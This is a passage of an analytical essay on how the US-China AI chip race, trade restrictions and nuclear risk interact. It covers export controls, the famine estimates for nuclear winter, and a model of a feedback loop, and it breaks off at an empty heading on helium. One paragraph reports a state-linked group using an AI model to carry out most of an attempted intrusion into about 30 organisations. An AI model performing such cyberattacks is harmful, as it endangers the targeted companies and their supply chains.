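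China's government seems to have reached the same conclusion about dependence and acted on it. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies held off because of guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities and wanted companies to use Chinese chips. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each. Around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland when Nvidia said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

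Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips in other countries' data centres. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's newest restricted chips had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU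 Remote Access* (2026).

The day after the announcement, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January 2027. The rest of the truce runs to 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that general licensing requirements and a ban on mineral exports for American military use remained in place. So China has suspended its most disruptive measures but kept the means to restore them.

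In the last days of November, Washington announced tariffs of 20% on Chinese goods, in line with the earlier agreement, and warned that it could double them if talks collapsed. On 30 November China said it would restrict exports of humanoid robots, and the same day three American departments and agencies warned companies about new Chinese rules, Martin reported for Bloomberg in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. One of the rules, Decree 835, lets Chinese authorities punish companies that help to carry out foreign sanctions or export controls that Beijing considers improper. Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026) notes that other measures could penalise companies for moving factories out of China. Companies may now be unable to obey both American and Chinese law, and one country can penalise them for adapting to the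 other's restrictions.

### How much a chip shortage slows AI

A shortage can make AI safer by delaying it. The length of the delay depends on how fast developers elsewhere are adding computing power:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of chips still available)

Suppose leading developers double their computing power every six months (an invented figure). A developer that can get only half as many chips is six months behind. With a quarter of the chips it is a year behind, and with a tenth it is about 20 months behind. The delay stays the same if the developer's chip supply then grows as fast as the leaders'.

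A shortage that slows growth is more serious than one that causes a single setback. If a restricted developer starts level with the leaders but its computing power doubles every nine months instead of every six, then after three years it has doubled four times while the leaders' has doubled six times. The restricted developer is then a year behind, and the gap grows by four months every year. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory are meant to slow growth in this way, whereas a ban on one model of chip mostly causes a single setback.

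The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This makes it look unlikely that export controls have delayed China by several years. Their actual effect is unclear, because without them the gap might have been almost as large or might have closed. Chinese developers have partly made up for having fewer chips by using more efficient methods, smuggled hardware and computers rented abroad.

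Slowing Chinese developers does not directly slow the most capable systems, which are American. It may help indirectly by giving American companies more room to be careful. In autumn 2026, several of them called for slower development, which Washington would find easier to accept with a lead of two years than with a lead of a few months. But if the Chinese government saw itself falling steadily further behind, it would have more reason to fear a decisive American advantage, and that fear could make sabotage or a preventive attack attractive.

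China's mineral controls could have slowed the leading AI developers. If China had strictly enforced its October 2025 rules, they would have affected the factories in Taiwan and elsewhere that make chips for American companies. The truce came before anyone could find out how much delay this would cause. American developers are also short of electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in, and restrictions on batteries and other electrical equipment would make that problem worse. Such shortages would be a poor substitute for a pause meant to make AI safer, because they delay careful and careless developers alike and last an arbitrary length of time, until governments settle their dispute or builders catch up.

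### Substitutes and lost visibility

Critics of the controls argue that they have helped China's chip industry by guaranteeing it customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies intensified work on their own chips after 2022, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C had made significant progress but remained behind Nvidia's products. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s also supports the critics' argument, because it shows that the government is willing to go without better foreign chips now to build up Chinese suppliers. But China's chip policy dates from 2014, so the controls probably sped up an effort that was already under way.

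The loss of visibility worries people who want to monitor dangerous AI, because deterrence and arms control both depend on knowing roughly what a rival is building. American chips offer some ways of finding out. The November 2026 rule illustrates Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. Exporters must obtain records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a Chinese company trains its models on Huawei chips in Guizhou, Washington gets no such records. A tighter rule therefore gives the United States more information about the remaining customers, but it loses sight of any who leave.

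It is harder to judge whether the controls encourage haste. A developer that expects to lose access to chips has reason to use them quickly, and Chinese companies did stockpile when they saw restrictions coming. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead may also make safety testing look like wasted time. But there is little direct evidence that developers in either country have cut back on testing because of trade restrictions, and a Chinese government in a desperate hurry would surely have let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Beijing may have thought its companies could get enough computing power elsewhere, although the November rule makes that harder.

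Trade conflict has not stopped the American and Chinese governments from discussing AI. The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons came two years after the first chip controls and a few weeks before the large set of new controls in December 2024. The United States announced its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen later that week. China complained that the rule departed from what the leaders had agreed, which suggests some loss of trust. That loss would matter more in negotiations over inspections, because each government would have to let the other's experts near its data centres and would wonder whether they had come to check safety or look for smuggled chips.

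### Trade's dependence on AI

AI also affects trade. The largest American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and much of that money buys servers, memory and chips from Asia. The World Trade Organization found that AI-related goods accounted for nearly half the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2025, though they make up a much smaller share of total goods trade.

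An invented example shows how that is possible. Suppose AI-related goods are 10% of world trade and grow by 20% in a year, while everything else grows by 2.5%. Total growth is 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 2.5 = 4.25%, and AI accounts for 2 of those 4.25 points, or 47%. If companies then cut back and trade in AI-related goods fell by 20%, total trade would grow by only 0.25%. Trade would almost stop growing but would not collapse, provided that the fall didn't spread to other goods.

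A fall in AI investment might well spread to the wider economy through share prices, bank loans and the incomes of people who build data centres. The World Economic Forum lists possible asset and industrial bubbles among the economic risks of the next few years. After the dot-com boom ended, Taiwan's exports fell by about 17% in 2001 and its economy shrank, though the recession in the United States was mild. Taiwan and South Korea would again be among the hardest hit. A fall in investment would probably also slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, so it could both damage trade and reduce the danger from AI.

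The boom has also hidden some of the cost of trade restrictions. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but the company's total revenue grew by 73% in a quarter with almost no sales there, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that other customers were waiting for those chips and that total revenue would not suffer. She may be right while demand exceeds supply. If AI investment fell, Nvidia would no longer have other customers waiting, and American companies would press much harder for access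 to China. That could lead to looser controls and warmer relations, or to a search for someone to blame.

### AI-assisted attacks on industry

AI could also disrupt trade by helping people attack the computers that run ports and factories. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. The model did most of the work, and the attackers got into a few of their targets. But they wanted information, and Anthropic reported no interruption to production. The account also comes from a company with an interest in how people see its product.

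The clearest cases of cyberattacks that stopped goods moving did not depend on AI. In 2017, malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine spread to the shipping company Maersk and disrupted terminals in several countries. An attack in 2025 halted production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks and left many of its suppliers without orders. There is no good public evidence that AI played an important part in the 2025 attack.

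These attacks suggest that AI would add to a weakness companies already have. It could let less skilled groups attempt attacks that once required a state's resources, and let a state attack many suppliers at once. AI can also help defenders find and repair faults first, but attackers may benefit sooner because factories often run old equipment that engineers can update only during a shutdown. Maersk got through the 2017 attack partly because its staff took bookings by hand while engineers rebuilt its network, which would be harder at a more automated port.

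## How nuclear use would spread through trade, food and finance

Cyberattacks have stopped ports and factories for weeks at a time, but nuclear weapons could destroy them. People far from any explosion might then lose food imports, fuel or savings. Researchers have modelled some of these effects for very large nuclear wars, but they know much less about how one or a few nuclear weapons would affect the world economy.

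### Cold War estimates of recovery

Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) count more than 30 studies from the 1950s to the 1980s on the economic effects of nuclear war, and only a few since. They wrote their review, *Global Nuclear Effects*, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

Most of the Cold War researchers expected the economy to recover. In 1973 the economists Dresch and Baum modelled a 500-megaton attack on the United States, equivalent to about 33,000 Hiroshima bombs. They estimated that American output could return to 80% of its pre-attack level within nine years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in a 1987 review for the government, concluded more optimistically that recovery from even a large exchange could take just a few years.

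Other researchers studied smaller attacks and reached much more pessimistic conclusions. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined a strike on American oil refineries by ten missiles, each with several warheads. The strike would destroy about two-thirds of the country's refining capacity, and the office thought nobody could calculate whether the economy would ever fully recover. In 1987 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated attacks on the United States, including one with 240 weapons aimed at the energy industry. They found that strikes on such industries could cripple the economy for decades and that most Americans would starve.

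The 240 weapons had yields of 200 or 550 kilotons, so they totaled at most 132 megatons, about a quarter of the attack that Dresch and Baum studied. The studies disagree mainly because they treat the links between industries differently. Suppose an attack destroys two-thirds of oil refining and a tenth of everything else, and refining is 3% of the economy. A model that adds up the surviving capacity gives a loss of about 12%. But if every other industry needs fuel in fixed proportion to its output, the loss is two-thirds, because farms, trucks and factories stop when the fuel runs out.

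A real economy would probably fall somewhere in between. Officials could ration fuel to farms and hospitals, and traders could import more if tankers still arrived. Trade would therefore help a damaged country work around its bottlenecks, and losing trade as well would make them much worse.

Most of the optimists also assumed that courts, property rights and markets would go on working. Writers for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, doubted this in 1982. They expected loan defaults, unpaid wages and lost ownership records, and thought recovery might take 40 or 50 years if it was possible at all. The Bank of Japan reopened its Hiroshima branch two days after the atomic bombing in 1945, but it could rely on a government and a banking system outside the city, which might not exist after hundreds of explosions.

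The studies also define recovery differently. In one of the MIT scenarios, 60% of Americans died. If output then returned to 80% of its earlier level, output per person would be twice what it was before, and by Dresch and Baum's measure the country would have largely recovered.

### From soot to famine

Food shortages could spread the harm much further than destroyed factories would. Bombs on cities and industrial areas would start firestorms that send soot into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would heat the soot and lift it above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would then spread around the world and block some of the sun for years. The ground would cool, monsoon rains would weaken, and crops would ripen late or die of cold. Countries that normally export grain would keep it for their own people, and those that depend on imports would go hungry once their stocks ran out.

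Governments sometimes restrict food exports even when harvests are good. India, Vietnam and other exporters did so with rice in 2007 and 2008, and its price roughly tripled. *International crop trade networks* (2019) simulates how such restrictions spread through trade among 176 countries. In the simulation, a country that loses imports cuts its own exports to compensate, which passes the shortage on to its customers. Of the four crops in the study (maize, rice, soy and wheat), rice was especially prone to these cascades.

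The best-known estimates of famine after a nuclear war come from Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022). They used models of climate, crops and fisheries to study six amounts of soot. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia. The last column of the table shows what it would take to feed everyone if governments shared the world's food equally instead of ending trade.

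| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons | Direct deaths, millions | Without food after two years if trade stops, millions | Enough for everyone with equal sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 | Yes |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 | Yes, if households halve their waste |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 | Barely, if households waste nothing |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 | Yes, with the measures for 47 |
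| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 | Yes, if households waste nothing and people eat all the crops now fed to animals |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 | No |

The famine figures already assume that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. They also assume that each country gives as many people as possible a survival ration and everyone else nothing.

In the smallest war, the end of trade causes the entire famine. World crop production falls by about 7%, a larger drop than in any year since records began in 1961, but enough food remains for everybody. In the same model, if countries stopped trading without a war and changed nothing else, domestic harvests could feed about 95% of people, leaving about 350 million without food.

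In the largest war, trade could save far fewer people, because the world's food calories fall by more than 70% even if people eat half the grain normally fed to animals and waste no food at home. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that the death tolls assume a complete end to food trade and limited adaptation. This is a serious criticism of the death toll for a war that produces 5 million tonnes of soot, but a fairly minor one for a war that produces 150 million.

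Equal sharing of food is no more realistic than a total ban on trade. In 2020 the world grew more than enough food, yet more than 700 million people were undernourished. The toll of a small or medium-sized war would fall somewhere between the estimates based on these two assumptions, depending largely on the policies of exporting governments.

The cold would do the most damage at high latitudes, often far from the fighting. If a war between India and Pakistan produced 37 million tonnes of soot, the cold would cut food calories by about 5% in India, 12% in Pakistan, 60% in the United States, 75% in China and 88% in Russia. These figures exclude bombed roads and poisoned fields, which would hurt the warring countries most, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make matters worse everywhere. They also exclude new crops or greenhouses, which would reduce the losses.

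### How much food would still move

Until recently, researchers assumed that food trade would either continue as now or stop. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models an intermediate case in which each country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest.

With 5 million tonnes of soot, some countries could lose half their imported maize. With 37 million tonnes, most countries would lose between half and all of their food imports, and with 150 million tonnes, imports would almost cease. In the larger wars, most trade would disappear even without export bans, because the cold would ruin harvests in the countries that export the most, and Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left.

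This model assumes that when a country's harvest falls, its exports and its own consumption fall by the same proportion, which favours importers. Take a country that grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 60 and exports 40. If its harvest fell by 30%, it would export 28 tonnes in the model and keep 42. A government that fed its own people first would export only 10 tonnes, and none if the harvest fell by 40%. On the other hand, the model assumes that importers don't find new suppliers, though they would certainly try.

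Jehn and colleagues also examined a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, which would leave farmers without fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. The typical loss of wheat yield was similar, but most countries lost only a quarter to a half of their food imports, because the damage was spread more evenly and the big exporters still had food to sell. A large nuclear war could cause both disasters at once, and many countries would then lose 70% to 100% of their imports.

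The war in Ukraine has tested the food system on a much smaller scale. *Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security* (2023) estimates that halving Ukraine's wheat exports would cut wheat on the world market by 3.8% and push about 4.8 million more people below the minimum diet. In the worst-hit countries, most of the loss came from restrictions by other suppliers rather than from Ukraine.

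Food trade held up better than that mechanism might suggest. *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports that buyers and sellers quickly found new partners and the network never broke apart. But the adjustment was very expensive, and disruption to Russian and Belarusian fertiliser raised costs for farmers almost everywhere. This is good evidence that trade could survive a nuclear strike that produced little soot. It is much weaker evidence that trade could survive a nuclear winter, when buyers would have few other sellers to turn to.

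Jehn and colleagues similarly found that the trade network in their model weakened slowly when they removed countries at random, but collapsed once they had removed the most active 10% to 20% of exporters.

### The dispute over soot

All the famine estimates depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and scientists disagree about that. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the results of Xia and colleagues with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect burning cities to produce less soot, spread it less widely and have milder consequences.

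The disagreement greatly changes the expected death toll. If a war that Xia and colleagues expect to produce 37 million tonnes of soot produced only 5 million, the number of people without food would fall from about 2.1 billion to 255 million, even with no trade.

*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* lists three uncertain quantities: the number of cities attacked, the smoke each one produces, and the share of the soot that rises high enough to last. These multiply together, so if each were half of what a modeller assumed, the amount of lasting soot would be an eighth of the original estimate.

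Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 provided a partial test of the nuclear winter models. Their smoke reached the stratosphere, where the sun heated it and lifted it further, as the models predict. But the fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table would. They support the models' account of how soot behaves at that height, but they don't show how much soot a burning city would send there.

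In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) considers nuclear winter much less well understood than blast, radiation and fallout, but thinks it might kill more people than all three combined. That seems a fair summary of the evidence. Food reserve planners have good reason to prepare for the higher estimates, but neither 2 billion nor 5 billion deaths is a settled forecast.

### Factories and electricity

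A large nuclear war would interrupt the supply of goods even if it produced no soot. *Global industrial disruption following nuclear war*, a preprint connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would reduce industrial output by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. If the two countries make roughly a fifth of the world's industrial goods, their own losses account for about 12 percentage points of the global decline. The other 8 or more would come from factories elsewhere that had lost suppliers or customers.

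Another summary of *Global industrial disruption following nuclear war* puts the worldwide fall in output at up to 25%, from the physical destruction of only 3% of industrial infrastructure. Such estimates depend heavily on how easily manufacturers can find substitutes, a question that already divided researchers in the 1970s and 1980s.

Neither estimate includes the effects of an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics and power grids. In 2008 a congressional commission concluded that a pulse attack could nearly halt the American economy. If cash machines and card payments stopped working, people would have to use cash, and later perhaps barter. Scouras, who served on the commission's staff, stresses that it said a catastrophe could follow, not that it would. He says the effects could range from minor electrical faults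 to the complete collapse of the grid.

### Banks, markets and data centres

Banks now keep most of their records on computers, often in cloud data centres that many companies share. A bank can keep copies in several cities, so destroying one building, or even one city, need not destroy anybody's savings.

The copies give less protection if the same event disables all of them. Every data centre needs electricity and telecommunications, and many are in countries that would be prominent targets. Stoutland and colleagues name Virginia, Beijing and London as the world's largest data-centre hubs. Thomson and Ingram, in *How would humans react to nuclear catastrophe*, estimate that about 60% of the world's servers are in the United States. New York, London, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Seoul, all leading financial centres, are in states that have nuclear weapons or that the United States has promised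 to defend with its own.

AI services would be disrupted along with the banks, since the most advanced systems also run in data centres. A company in a country that escaped attack might lose access to software hosted abroad, and could not quickly build a replacement if the fighting had also stopped chip production in East Asia. The more businesses rely on AI for ordinary work, the more of that work would stop. Stoutland and colleagues list this growing dependence among the topics researchers have not yet studied.

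Fear could spread the damage to places where computers and power still worked. Investors would sell, lenders would stop lending, and companies unable to get credit would stop ordering goods. Most insurers have excluded war, including nuclear war, from their standard policies since the attacks of 11 September 2001. A shipowner who could not get insurance might keep an undamaged ship in port, even if it carried food.

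Markets give little warning of any of this. Stoutland and colleagues describe University of Chicago research which found that shares in companies based in likely target cities fell relative to others during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The falls were small compared with the public's fear of war. Traders had a sound reason not to sell, because nobody would be there to settle the trade after a nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, one financial research firm put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war at 10% and still advised its clients to stay invested.

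That logic holds for a war that ends everything, but it applies poorly to a single strike, after which markets would reopen and heavy borrowers could lose a great deal. Investors who ignore this possibility also have no reason to reward companies for keeping backup suppliers or larger inventories.

### Grounds for expecting recovery

Some countries could cope without trade for longer than the bleakest accounts imply. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers an extreme case in which the United States can grow no crops, catch no fish and import nothing. The country has far more stored food per person than most others, and its industry is varied enough that most of it might keep running without trade. That could give the country time to start making food by other means before the stores ran out.

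The United States would be a likely target in a nuclear war, however, so it could not count on that industry remaining intact. The result is more encouraging if the war happens elsewhere, but less so for most other countries, which have smaller stockpiles and fewer kinds of factory.

New Zealand is a useful example of how a distant country might manage. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how the country could feed itself on frost-resistant crops if all its trade stopped. The calculation leaves out food already waiting for export, mostly dairy products and frozen meat, which would feed people for a while.

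New Zealand would have problems besides food. A 2024 study for the Toda Peace Institute, summarised by Stoutland and colleagues, concluded that the loss of trade, finance, energy and digital services would severely test even the most resilient societies. Even farmers who grew frost-resistant potatoes would still need diesel and spare tractor parts to harvest them.

### Limited use and countries that are not hit

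Researchers have concentrated on huge nuclear wars, but recent war games and crises point more often to the use of a few weapons. In NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (October 2026), Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that even a "limited" exchange could sharply raise food prices, disable water and power systems, and cause economic shocks far beyond the blast zone, when people would most need their governments to function.

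Ritchie bases his argument on earlier research into systemic risk, cascading disasters, the collapse of civilisations, and climate and conflict. That research makes a cascade plausible, but we can't infer from it how likely one is after a particular strike. A demonstration explosion over the sea, a weapon used against troops and one that destroyed a major port would have very different effects. Scouras thinks some nuclear wars might have little impact outside their region, at least if we count only direct and immediate physical damage, which leaves out effects on food prices and investor confidence.

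People who expect a cascade often cite the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, the Covid-19 pandemic and the Fukushima nuclear accident, which show how far a local problem can spread. But the world economy recovered from all three, and none made people fear that more cities would be destroyed, as a nuclear attack on a city could.

Researchers have paid especially little attention to countries that are not hit. Thomson and Ingram warn that societies in the southern hemisphere might collapse, because at least 70% of world trade is "in or with the North". But that figure includes trade among northern countries, so it doesn't measure how much Brazil or Kenya depends on the North. It would be better to estimate how long each country could manage without particular goods, such as fertiliser, medicines and spare parts.

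A model of the economic effects of nuclear use would have to separate the effects of the weapons from those of the war around them. Bloomberg's estimate that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion does not include nuclear use, so much of the economic damage might come before the first nuclear explosion. No published model compares such a war with and without limited nuclear use.

In March 2025, the University of Maryland received a grant for a study, led by Steve Fetter, of how limited nuclear use would damage infrastructure and institutions. The United States' National Academies have called for models that combine damage to infrastructure with failures of government and society. Their *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) also allows for human responses that reduce or add to the initial harm. Those responses will be the hardest part to model, because nobody knows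 whether people would stay at work, accept one another's money and keep selling food abroad after the first nuclear attack since 1945.

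## Whether the links form a self-reinforcing loop

A nuclear war would cripple trade, but it would also destroy data centres and cut off the supply of chips, so it would hardly speed up the race for advanced AI. If the three risks form a self-reinforcing loop, the nuclear part of it must be tension rather than war, meaning the threats, alerts and arms build-ups that come before anyone uses a weapon.

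Several links can each do harm without forming a loop. Suppose competition over AI leads governments to restrict trade, and both the competition and the restrictions raise nuclear tension. None of these three links leads from nuclear tension back to AI or trade, so a sudden rise in AI competition would increase trade restrictions and nuclear tension, but the added tension would not intensify the competition or the restrictions.

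### How much a loop adds

Suppose AI competition raises trade restrictions, trade restrictions raise nuclear tension, and nuclear tension raises AI competition. Suppose also that all three could be scored on a common scale, and that each link passes on half of any change.

A surprisingly good new model then raises AI competition by 1 point. Trade restrictions rise by 0.5 and nuclear tension by 0.25, and AI competition rises by a further 0.125. That last figure (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) is the *loop gain*, the share of the original shock that comes back after one lap. On the next lap the 0.125 comes back as about 0.016, and later laps add even less. The total is

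final size of the shock = 1 ÷ (1 − loop gain) = 1 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 1.14

so the loop makes the first shock 14% bigger. If each link passes on 0.9 of a change, the loop gain is 0.729 and the shock grows to about 3.7 times its original size. If the gain reaches 1, every lap adds as much as the one before, and the shock keeps growing until something outside the ring stops it.

A link can also dampen a shock. If nuclear tension frightened governments into slowing the AI race, the third link would be −0.5 and the loop would shrink the shock by 11%.

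| Strength of the three links | Loop gain | Final size of a shock of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.14 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 3.69 |
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.89 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.081 | 1.09 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the real strengths, and researchers have no agreed scale for something like "AI competition".

The loop's strength depends heavily on its weakest link. With two links at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the loop adds only 9%, so anyone who claims that the loop is powerful needs good evidence for every link.

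The table also shows that the risks can compound badly without forming a loop, and can raise nuclear tension more than a closed loop does. In the last row, nothing returns to AI competition, but nuclear tension still rises by 0.81. With three links at 0.5, the loop closes and nuclear tension rises by only 0.29.

If a lap of the strong loop took two years, the shock would grow to 1.7 after two years and 2.6 after six, giving governments several chances to interrupt it. Real links also probably don't pass on a fixed share of every change. A government may ignore ten small provocations and react strongly to the eleventh, or retaliate for months and then stop, as Washington and Beijing did in their 2025 trade truce.

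More than one path may also connect two of the risks. Perry World House argues that concern about AI has encouraged international cooperation that has already modestly reduced nuclear risks. Suppose this adds a direct path of −0.2 from AI competition to nuclear tension in the half-strength ring, alongside the path through trade. Nuclear tension then rises by 0.05 instead of 0.25 on the first lap, and the loop adds less than 3%.

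### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

If all three links were strong, a large shock to any part of the loop, such as a new AI model or a war, would spread to the other parts in turn. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was such a shock, since it disrupted trade and brought nuclear threats within days.

The economic damage spread fast and then faded. The European Union bought about 45% of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. The European gas price rose above €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, but was around €50 six months later, after a mild winter and large purchases of liquefied gas from elsewhere. World food prices reached a record high in March 2022 and by December were slightly lower than a year earlier, but poor importing countries suffered badly in the meantime.

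On 27 February 2022 President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces to a higher level of readiness, citing hostile statements by NATO leaders and the West's economic measures against Russia. This is unusually direct evidence that trade restrictions can raise nuclear tension, although a leader's stated reasons may be excuses. Putin seems mainly to have wanted to keep NATO out of the war, and he might well have made the same threat without any sanctions.

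The United States kept its forces at their normal alert level and postponed a missile test so that Russia would not misread it. Trade may also have helped ease tensions. As Russia lost European customers, it came to depend more on China, and in November 2022 Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, later said he had reason to believe that China had warned Russia against using them.

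The war in Ukraine also led the United States and its allies to restrict chip sales to Russia almost at once. In October 2022 Washington imposed much larger controls on China. American officials justified those controls by China's military use of AI and their wish to keep a large lead over China, reasons they would have had without the war.

Ukraine made roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers that print circuits, until fighting stopped production at its two main neon plants. Prices soared, but chipmakers had stocks and found other suppliers, so chip production continued.

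Little evidence supports the last link in the loop, from nuclear tension to AI competition. AI companies began to rush for commercial reasons, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The war in Ukraine did speed up military AI, especially in drones that can find a target after losing contact with their operators. But armies wanted these drones because of radio jamming and a shortage of soldiers, and would have wanted them even without Putin's nuclear threats.

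### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that President Trump has long said the war's purpose is to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, so this shock began with nuclear fears. The most intense fighting wound down in April, and a preliminary ceasefire followed in June. But Demir's (2026) *Oil rises, shipping in Strait of Hormuz slows after renewed US-Iran attacks* reports that by mid-July the United States had struck about 140 more targets and Iran said it had retaliated. The war had still not ended in late November.

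It is now harder to tell how close Iran is to a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, lost access to Iran's enrichment sites after earlier Israeli and American strikes in June 2025. It cannot verify where 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is. By the agency's own measure, that would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack.

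Fear of an Iranian bomb led to strikes, the strikes led Iran to shut inspectors out, and without inspections, outsiders have more to fear. This is the clearest self-reinforcing loop in either war, and neither AI nor trade plays a part in it. Iran has not yet visibly rushed to build a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

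### Oil finds other routes

The war disrupted trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's seaborne oil and liquefied natural gas before the fighting. Iran tried to close the strait, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. From March to September, world oil output averaged about 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026).

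Exporters gradually found ways around the disruption. Ya Libnan's *Iran War Updates* (2026) quotes the head of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, as saying that a pipeline to the Red Sea could now carry 7 million barrels a day, up from 2 million. By early October, the shipping analysts Kpler estimated that crude oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz were at 74% of their pre-war level, down about 3.5 million barrels a day. Ports outside the strait were exporting more than twice as much as before the war. Financial Express' *India 'deeply concerned' as Hormuz attacks hit war-time high* reports that Kpler concluded total crude exports from the Middle East were back at their pre-war level.

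Other figures for the same month look much worse. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Status Today* reports that the International Monetary Fund's ship tracker recorded only four transits of the strait on 18 October, against about 85 on a normal day. But many tankers had switched off their tracking signals to avoid attack, so the tracker missed much of the oil. The IEA's estimates, which lie between the two, put the Gulf's October crude shipments at 82% of their earlier volume and its total oil exports, which include refined fuels, at 74%.

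World oil supply overtook demand in October for the first time since the war began, partly because people were using less oil. The IEA expects demand to fall by 2.7 million barrels a day over the year. The market absorbed the shock partly by pricing some buyers out, and Brent crude, at around $95 a barrel in late November, still cost roughly 30% more than before the war.

The recovery in exports may also have provoked more attacks. The British navy's shipping monitors recorded more than 30 incidents in October, up from an average of about ten a month. Analysts quoted in HotNews.ro's *Atacurile iraniene din Strâmtoarea Ormuz, la cel mai ridicat nivel* think Iran was losing influence over the strait as exports recovered, and struck harder to force concessions from Washington. If they are right, a buffer that protects oil buyers can make the fighting worse. Supporters of the separate-risks view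 tend to overlook this possibility.

The wars in Ukraine and Iran have worsened each other's effects on diesel supply. Attacks on Russian energy infrastructure reduced Russia's diesel exports while the Gulf was also exporting less refined fuel. *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that European diesel still cost 77% more in mid-November than before the Iran war. The shortage also gave Washington a reason to calm the war in Ukraine. In October Trump announced a diesel deal with Russia and claimed that Russia and Ukraine would stop attacking each other's infrastructure. A month later the IEA described attacks on Russian energy sites as persistent, so any pause was short or incomplete.

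### Helium and the chip factories

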